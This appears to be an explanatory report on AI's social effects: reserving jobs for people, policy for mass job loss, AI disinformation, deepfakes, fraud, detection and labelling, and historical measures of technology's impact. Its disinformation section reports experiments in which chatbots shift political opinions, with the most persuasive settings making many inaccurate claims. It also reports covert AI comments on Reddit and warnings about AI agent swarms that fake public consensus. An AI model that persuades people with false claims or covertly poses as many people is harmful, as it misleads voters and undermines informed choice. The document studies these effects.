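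Gates also wants to reserve some work for people even when machines could do it. He compares this to a nature reserve, according to GeekWire, and the people who cared for his father through Alzheimer's disease partly inspired the idea. He told Axios that child care and jury service were clear candidates. People in protected teaching and medical jobs could still use AI to improve their work. In other fields, society might phase AI in over years or decades. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) asks who would choose the jobs.

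Korinek and Suh, quoted in Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, offer some theoretical support for reserving jobs for people. They show that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, could keep workers scarce and wages growing even when full automation is possible. Reserving only a few professions would protect the people in them, but it would do little for wages elsewhere if millions of others were competing for the remaining work. Customers would also pay more for the protected services.

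Etzioni also disagrees with Gates about institutions. He thinks existing US agencies should adopt better policies, because building new agencies would be slow, and Gates himself says there is no time to move slowly.

### What governments have enacted

By late 2026, governments had put little in place that could handle job losses as large as those in the extreme scenario. From 2018, South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it did not tax robots themselves. US tax law moved the other way in July 2025, when Congress made the immediate deduction for new equipment permanent. The same law extended federal student grants to job courses as short as eight weeks, starting in July 2026. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme that produced the wage-insurance results, stopped accepting newly displaced groups of workers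 in July 2022 because Congress let its authorisation lapse.

Ordinary unemployment insurance remains the main protection for people who lose their jobs. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks and replaces roughly half of a typical worker's pay, but payments are capped, so well-paid professionals get a much smaller share of theirs. It doesn't cover graduates who have never had a job, the group with the clearest signs of harm so far.

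### Which of the five tests would mass job loss fail?

Measurement is the easiest of the five tests, because governments would detect mass unemployment within months. They can avoid disputes about its cause by helping anyone who loses a job. Trade Adjustment Assistance required proof that imports were to blame, and it reached few of the workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition.

Governments can replace lost pay with cash at almost any scale their country can afford, but there is no proven remedy for lost careers. Retraining and wage insurance help some people return to work, though they probably help least when many occupations are losing jobs at once.

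Governments have the power to tax and spend, so the main doubt is whether they will want to use it. Gates told Axios that his plan needs the largest tax change of his lifetime at a time when politics is more polarised than he has ever seen it. The owners of AI companies and data centres would pay, and they have more influence than unemployed graduates. But displaced lawyers and managers vote, and they may be harder to ignore than the factory workers who lost their jobs in the China shock.

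The extreme scenario diverges from the milder ones almost entirely after 2027, so a government that waited until the data ruled out the milder scenarios would have about two years to act. The pandemic payments show that two years is enough to send out money, but it is very little time to redesign a tax system or build good training programmes.

How easily a government can make up for lost work depends on who loses it. Money alone can compensate a 58-year-old manager for the years until retirement, but it can't so easily replace the experience a 23-year-old misses by never getting a first job. Even if national employment recovered completely within ten years, that young person could still be worse off, as many factory workers were after the China shock.

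## How much harm does AI disinformation do, and do the defences work?

By late 2026, no one had shown that AI disinformation changed the result of a national election, but criminals were using AI to steal hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In experiments, chatbots can shift people's political opinions by several points, though most of the shift fades within months. Gates hoped in 2023 that public scepticism and AI detectors would defend against disinformation, but both have so far been weaker than he expected.

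Disinformation can change what people believe, change how they vote, cost them money, or make them distrust genuine evidence. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone may believe a false story about a candidate they were never going to support, and a scammer can use a cloned voice to steal money without changing anyone's politics. People who recognise a fake can still come to doubt genuine recordings.

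### Changed beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest experiment on AI persuasion. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

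The models persuaded people mostly by supplying facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of posters, videos and posts, which people can't question.

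The most persuasive models were also the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the figure was 62% when it was told to supply information and 78% otherwise. With the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. A campaign that cared only about persuasion would still spread the falsehoods.

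In a companion study in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results for three elections. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a traditional advert. A chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, where voters' views of the candidates may have been less fixed, the shift was about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

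The newest experiments, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid to research the issues and offered prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them made no significant difference. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI reply as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

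| Experiment | People | Immediate effect | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policy issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, US election | About 2,300 | 1.5 to 3.9 points among opponents | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy issues | 2,782 whom the researchers surveyed again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after about ten months |

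Participants in the 2026 experiments were barely able to tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. If that holds generally, the accuracy of AI persuasion depends on the people who build and deploy the models, because audiences won't notice the false claims.

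The harm from persuasive AI comes from the false claims, and from giving whoever controls the most persuasive system an advantage unrelated to the merits of their case. A changed opinion isn't a harm in itself. Someone persuaded by a good argument has lost nothing, and Waldron describes another study in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

### Why a paid conversation differs from daily life

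Researchers pay people to sit through these conversations, whereas a voter at home can close the window after one message and will hear the other side from friends, television and rival campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) makes this point about both 2025 studies and adds that exposure to such a chatbot is often voluntary. In the 2026 debating experiments, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and very few people spend that long on a political advert.

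Reach may therefore matter more than persuasiveness. A message that is twice as persuasive as another but reaches a hundredth as many people changes fewer minds.

However, some people now ask chatbots for political advice without being paid to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to vote strategically for mayor and was advised to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass. Claude had no instructions to promote Bass, so this isn't disinformation, but it shows that getting voters' attention is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to favour one side could reach voters who already ask it for advice.

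### Changed votes

Few people change their vote after talking to a chatbot. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that in the US experiment, one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to the chatbot that supported her, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking to the one that supported him.

Suppose a million people vote and half of them oppose a candidate. If 5% of those opponents talk to the candidate's chatbot and one in 21 switches, about 1,190 people change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2,380 votes, or 0.24 percentage points, which is about the margin by which Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020. If only a third of the switches lasted until polling day, the effect would be 0.08 points, and a rival's chatbot could cancel it. AI persuasion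 on this scale could decide only a very close race.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. Signing a petition takes a minute, though, and the experiments did not test whether AI can get people to vote.

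Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected to see a great many deepfakes. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University analysed 78 cases from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were seven times as common as AI fakes.

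In the best-known American case of 2024, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact reported that the man who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Two of that autumn's most damaging falsehoods, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little help from AI.

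A count of known deepfakes will miss those that circulate in private messages, and journalists may not recognise the most convincing ones as fake. But an unknown fake that changed the result of a national election would have had to reach many people without any of them exposing it.

In 2025, the fakes became more convincing but had no clear effect on election results. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a faked news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She won with about 63% of the vote. In the Netherlands the same month, Geert Wilders apologised after journalists discovered that two of his party's MPs were running a Facebook page that published AI images attacking a rival. During Canada's spring election, some of what looked like political disinformation was fraud that used deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney to advertise fake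 investments.

### The 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm campaign, the main users of AI imagery were the campaigns themselves. By May, researchers at Wesleyan University had found 33 political ads made or altered with AI, costing about $20 million. By early September they had found at least 164, costing just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The count passed 220 in mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). The New York Times put spending at $137 million, as reported in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

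That $137 million is a little over 1% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for political advertising in the election cycle. The Wesleyan researchers stress that they miss many ads, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. As of September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer.

Republican candidates and groups had paid for about 80% of the ads. Many placed an opponent next to unpopular figures from the opponent's own party. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes others that show defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game containing a "Death to America" card. A viewer would probably recognise the board game as satire, but could mistake an invented dinner for news footage.

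The effect of AI ads on votes is unclear. Ten days before the election, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that it was yet to be seen. Republicans ran most of the AI ads, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the ads could have saved a few Republican seats in a bad year for the party. Measuring the effect would require an experiment, such as showing an AI ad in some randomly chosen areas and an ordinary attack ad in others.

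### When a chatbot is merely wrong

Voters can also get false information from a chatbot that nobody has told to deceive them. This is misinformation but not disinformation, and it needs a different remedy. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, the company can correct it, but a propagandist will look for a way around any fix the company makes.

In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had found similar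 results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

Other tests found more errors, partly because they asked harder questions. In May, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) collected more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and the chatbots did not give the address's congressional district in 48% of cases.

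Chatbots' answers about elections seem to be improving. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) compared two rounds of tests and found fewer errors in the second, but the chatbots still did not consistently send voters to official election websites. Even an accurate answer can keep someone from voting if it leaves out a deadline.

Disinformation can easily spread the same way errors do. Schaul and Duncan traced many mistakes to websites that also seemed to be written with AI. A hostile government could deliberately publish pages with false claims for chatbots to repeat. Users would then receive disinformation from a company that did not intend to deceive them.

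### Fraud

Fraud is the easiest of the four harms to count. Americans reported losses of almost $21 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. About 22,000 of the roughly one million complaints mentioned AI. Those complaints involved losses of around $890 million, about 4% of the total, mostly from investment scams.

The true share could be larger or smaller. Victims rarely know whether software wrote the messages that won their trust, so many cases of AI fraud probably go uncounted. But a complaint may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading program. Many victims also never report the fraud.

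Fraud losses were rising quickly before generative AI was widely available. They roughly tripled from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period. They then doubled by 2025, so growth slowed slightly, whereas one would expect it to have sped up if AI had become the main cause of fraud. Growth might have slowed more without AI, however.

How AI helps fraudsters is well understood. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. About 12% clicked the link in a generic message. When AI researched each recipient and wrote a personal email, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The AI cost far less than an expert, so criminals can now afford to target people who weren't previously worth an expert's time. Gates wrote in August 2026 that even criminals "with very limited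 skills" could target individuals, companies and governments, as Pringle reported.

Deepfakes make the rarer, larger thefts possible. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received an email and suspected it was a scam, but dropped those doubts after joining a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee transferred about $25 million.

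### Do people learn to be sceptical?

Gates was hopeful because people have learned to recognise scam emails. Those emails usually contain a clue, such as a strange address or an implausible story, but a good deepfake may have no visible flaw.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes, with about 86,000 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. They scored 57% on video and 62% on audio. Training and other aids raised accuracy to about 65%. Most of the studies used older fakes, so people probably do worse on those made in late 2026. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, people who heard a real voice and its AI clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time.

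Measures against disinformation can also make people doubt true information. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot fake political videos, but did lead them to disbelieve real ones. Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checking, media-literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in both false and true statements.

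Such a trade is usually bad, because most of what people see is genuine. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 clips in someone's feed are fake, and a judge is equally accurate on real and fake clips.

| Accuracy | Fakes caught, out of 20 | Genuine clips rejected, out of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57%, like the average person judging video | 11 | 421 |
| 78% | 16 | 216 |
| 99% | 20 | 10 |

The average person would wrongly reject 421 genuine clips while catching 11 fakes. Someone who believed every clip would make 20 mistakes, compared with the average person's 430. In ordinary life people do better than this because they suspect few of the clips they see, but the example shows that more suspicion doesn't help unless people also get better at telling fakes from genuine clips.

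Scepticism helps more when people check the source and ignore how the clip looks. Sam Wineburg and colleagues taught American high-school students to leave an unfamiliar website and check what other sources say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. In a 2022 study of 499 students, six lessons made them noticeably better at judging online sources. The same habit works against cloned voices: a parent who gets a call that sounds like their kidnapped child can hang up and ring the child's number. Gates was right that people can learn, but they have to learn a routine, and a frightened parent may not follow it.

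### Can machines do better?

AI detectors often score above 90% on test sets built by researchers. Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024, in 52 languages, and tested detectors on them. Openly available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than they had on earlier test sets, on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but the best one for video was right only about 78% of the time, and none matched a human forensic expert.

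The table above shows that a platform scanning every upload with 78% accuracy would wrongly flag 216 genuine clips for every 16 fakes it caught. Detectors are more useful to a newsroom that already suspects a clip is fake and can combine the result with other evidence. They also go out of date, because new generators leave different traces.

Provenance marks avoid this contest by recording where a file came from. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes two kinds. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the file, and SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image that can survive a screenshot. OpenAI was previewing a website where anyone could check an image for either mark. The company acknowledged that provenance tools are not a complete solution.

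Metadata that marks a file as AI-made often disappears when someone posts the file. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was fake, in a notice in the description, where few would look. The same month, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos across major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. A forger can also use an open model that adds no mark, so an unmarked file may still be AI-made.

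Even a label that stays attached may not make content much less influential. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that telling people AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime, and many still relied on the confession despite a warning that the video was fake. Labels can also make people doubt true information, as general warnings do. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people believed headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false.

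Incomplete labelling can also make unlabelled fakes more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this effect in 2020 with false headlines, when only some of them carried a warning. If platforms label 30% of AI content, viewers may take the other 70% to be real. It may be more useful to mark genuine material, so that a broadcaster or camera maker can prove that a recording is authentic. This would not expose fakes, but it would protect the credibility of true evidence, which the other defences tend to damage.

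### The liar's dividend

Because convincing deepfakes exist, anyone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, after his own press office had appeared to confirm it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

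Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals, and some then read a false denial that the researchers had written for the politician. When the scandal was reported in writing, the denial raised support for the politician, even among supporters of the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. The denial had little effect when people saw the scandal on video.

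That last result is encouraging only if people keep trusting video. The researchers ran the experiments before anyone could make a convincing video from a sentence of instructions, and viewers in 2026 have much more reason to suspect that a clip is fake. After a deepfake appeared in the Texas Senate race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would start doubting what is real. Repeating the video experiments now would show whether the protection still exists.

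The experiments did not find that false denials lowered trust in the media generally. But in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that deepfakes themselves could reduce trust. They showed 2,005 British adults versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

Alarm about deepfakes could do the same damage. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* cites early research suggesting that this alarm undermines faith in election results. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI has changed political misinformation very little, count the liar's dividend among AI's real dangers.

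### Does supply matter, or only demand?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. AI makes false content easier to produce, but the internet already held far more of it than anyone could read. A small minority, mostly committed partisans, consume most of it because it suits what they already think. Higher-quality fakes add little, since crude ones satisfy these readers just as well. Personalised messages also compete with everything else for people's limited attention.

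This argument fits the elections of 2024 and 2025 well. It explains why cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes, and why a convincing fake bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal did not stop her from winning. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adds that people share political content partly to show whose side they are on, and accuracy hardly matters for that purpose. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of the people who make such content, found that influencers and consultants often keep their use of AI obvious because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation.

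The main objection is that AI now does more than produce content. In a 2026 article in Science, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of "swarms" of AI agents that run thousands of accounts, remember earlier conversations, adjust to what works and create the appearance of public consensus. People often take their views from what others seem to think, so a fake consensus might influence someone who would ignore a false article. The accounts would also be hard to detect because, unlike older bots that posted identical text, each could write differently.

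A little evidence comes from real online discussions rather than surveys. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In a draft that became public in 2025, they reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as those of ordinary users. But the forum's members want to hear opposing arguments, so they are an unusually receptive audience. Nobody in the forum appears to have identified the accounts as AI during the months they were active. The researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

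Personalisation is the weakest objection to Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument. It never added more than one point in the 2025 Science experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Conversation and coordination may be stronger objections. Nobody has yet measured how a large swarm affects opinion, so the demand argument, though well supported for single fakes, is largely untested for large numbers of them.

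A lack of demand doesn't protect people from fraud. Nobody wants a fake call from their bank the way a partisan may want a false story to be true, but a criminal needs only a few victims among thousands of attempts. Making fakes cheaper to produce therefore matters much more for fraud than for politics. Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside for similar reasons.

### Which of these harms can people manage?

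On the five tests of manageability, fraud does best, and the loss of trust in true evidence does worst.

Officials can measure fraud in money, even if they can't say how much of it involves AI. Political harm is harder to measure. The Wesleyan count depends on news reports, disclaimers and students watching ads, and researchers outside AI companies see little of what chatbots tell voters. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can see how these systems affect politics. Trust has no comparable measure. People in a healthy society should distrust some things, so a fall in average trust could be good or bad.

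The best countermeasures to fraud don't require anyone to recognise a fake. A company can require a second person to call a known number before approving a large transfer, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. Both work equally well however good the deepfake is. Elections have no equivalent safeguard, because voters can believe a video without anyone else's approval.

The banks and platforms that could stop scams often lack a motive to do so. American banks usually owe nothing to customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. British banks, by contrast, have had to refund most such customers since October 2024, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. Platforms may even profit from scams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams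 and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

More than 30 US states had regulated AI in political advertising by June 2026, even though politicians run such ads themselves. Most of these states require disclaimers, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Courts limit how far such laws can go. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted free speech, and blocked another that would have made platforms remove such deepfakes.

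The time available to respond depends on the harm. Reported fraud losses have been doubling about every three years, slowly enough for banks and legislators to respond. A fake video can affect an election within hours. Gates imagined one that showed a candidate robbing a bank, released on the morning of the vote, which news outlets and the campaign would need several hours to disprove. A campaign can prepare for such a fake, but no court or regulator could act before the polls closed.

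Banks can refund lost money and police sometimes recover it, but the harm to an election is much harder to repair. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services reported a covert campaign on TikTok for the leading candidate. The ruling cancelled more than nine million votes, and many of those voters thought the annulment was the real fraud. Romania voted again in May 2025.

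## How can the size of a technological change be measured?

Which technological change is the largest depends on the measure, just as Russia is the largest country by area and India is the largest by population. Gates, Pichai and Harari could therefore each have meant something different when they ranked AI above earlier inventions. Economists, historians and forecasters have more exact measures, but these rank the same technologies differently.

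### How much poorer would people be without it?

The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that wide use of a technology is poor evidence of its importance. He was responding to the assumption, held by most historians in the early 1960s, that railways had been indispensable to American growth. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and no better otherwise, nearly everyone would have used them, but the country would have gained almost nothing.

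Fogel instead estimated the "social saving" of railways, which is how much more society would have had to pay to do the same things without them. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the usual formula:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity bought at the new price

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel first estimated how much railroads saved in 1890 on shipping wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South. According to Lance Davis's review of Fogel's 1964 book, Fogel compared the cost of rail and water transport on 30 of 825 possible routes. He added the cost of lost cargo, slower journeys and frozen canals to the price of water transport. The estimated saving was 0.6% of national output. Shorter trips within each region added between about 1% and 2.8%, depending partly on whether Americans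 without railroads would have improved their roads and dug 5,000 more miles of canals. Fogel's upper limit for the saving on all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7%.

Davis expresses the result as a delay, saying that without railways Americans would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March that year. This seems to fit only the smallest of Fogel's figures. If income per person grew by 2% a year, making up a loss of 0.6% would take between three and four months, but making up 4.7% would take about two and a half years.

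The estimated saving from railroads depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving would have been more than a third of US national income. In similar studies of Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, the estimates were roughly 20% to 40% of national income. Even for the United States, the economic historian Albert Fishlow estimated a saving about twice as large as Fogel's figure.

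Some critics thought Fogel's method exaggerated the gain, because the formula assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the old price. When the price elasticity of demand is 1, the true gain to customers is 69% of the social saving if the price halves, and only 26% if it falls to a tenth. Fogel accepted the objection, and correcting for it would have cut his figure for farm goods by 28%.

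Others thought he had left out too much. The economist Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and produce more cheaply, which might make the benefit ten times as large. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the retailer Sears as one, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) estimated that removing the railways would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that new canals would have made up only 13% of the loss.

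Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, used census records of factories to measure some of the wider benefits. In many counties, an extra dollar spent on materials, wages or equipment would have produced more than a dollar's worth of goods. Railways gave factories there better access to customers and supplies, so the factories expanded. Without railways, but with the same population, US productivity would have been 5.5% lower in 1890. Adding 2.7% for more expensive transport, a figure taken from Fogel, brings the loss to 8.2%. If the population is also allowed to shrink, because fewer immigrants would have come, the productivity loss alone rises to 27%. The estimated effect of the railways therefore depends on whether it includes their effect on population.

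Social saving gives some odd rankings. Leunig reports estimates that steam engines were worth about 0.2% of British GDP in 1800, while toll roads were worth at least 1.65% in 1815. He calculates that Ford's production line for a single model of car was worth about 1% of US GDP in 1916. Steam's figure is probably low in large part because Britain still had few steam engines in 1800.

### How much did it add to growth?

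Growth accounting divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Steam's contribution has two parts. The first is the growth in steam power per worker, multiplied by the share of national income earned from steam engines. The second is the fall in the cost of steam power, weighted by steam power's importance in the economy.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how much steam added to Britain's yearly growth between 1850 and 1870. Steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year and income from engines was 1.2% of national income, so the extra engines added 5.2 × 0.012, or about 0.06 percentage points. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points. Railways, which ran entirely on steam, added 0.26 points.

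| Period | Steam's contribution to yearly growth in British output per worker |
| --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 points |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 points |

Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels in most places, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. Electricity took about 40 years to have its largest effect. Crafts (2001) estimates in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that electricity added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth in the 1920s. The figure rises to roughly 1 point if it includes the gains from factories redesigned around electric motors.

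Computers and telecommunications raised productivity faster than steam did. They added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001. With compounding, computing raised American output per worker by about 30% in under 30 years, compared with about 23% in 150 years for steam in Britain.

Part of this difference arises because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year. Without it, computing's total would also be about 23%, though it would still have taken only a fifth of the time.

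Growth accounting also doesn't measure how much slower growth would have been without steam, since people would have spent some of the money for engines on water wheels and canals instead. And it leaves out benefits that spread beyond the machines themselves. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". That may have mattered more than any one machine, but it can't be measured in horsepower.

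### How different was life before and after?

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It found that most people who read this definition imagined something much smaller, so it published a chart of six measures of human welfare and power over recorded history to show what it meant.

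Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, describes data from 1000 BCE to 2000. World life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until about 1800, and was about 66 by 2000. Income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between roughly $90 and $200 for most of the period, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Extreme poverty began to fall in the nineteenth century, while energy use, military power and the share of people living in democracies began to rise steeply.

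No other event in the record changed these trends nearly as much as the industrial revolution. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10% of humanity, but it had no lasting effect on any of them. Curing every cancer would add about 2.8 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the rise in the world average since 1800. In a shorter companion piece, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* (2017), Muehlhauser sums up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened."

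The charts show when life changed but not what caused the change. Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause and admits this could well be wrong. He found no long records of happiness or social trust. He also suspects that slavery, which he could not chart, did not follow the same pattern until about 1900. The figures for energy and military power cover only the leading societies of East and West.

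Farming is missing from the chart because it mostly began before written records. A longer chart might show it as a setback. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, guesses on his blog Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread, because more people lived under harsh hierarchies or in slavery.

### The Technological Richter Scale

In the 2024 book *On the Edge*, the forecaster Nate Silver introduced a judgement-based scale that ranks inventions by their effect on society, much as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes.

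| Level | Silver's description | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone uses but doesn't spread | A family's better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A product on sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
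| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, farming, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
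| 10 | A technology that begins a new epoch for the planet | AI that takes control from humans |

The scale is logarithmic, so each level has ten times the effect of the level below. A level 9 invention has 100 times the effect of a level 7, and half a level is a factor of about 3.2. Silver also expects inventions at each level to be about ten times as rare as those at the level below.

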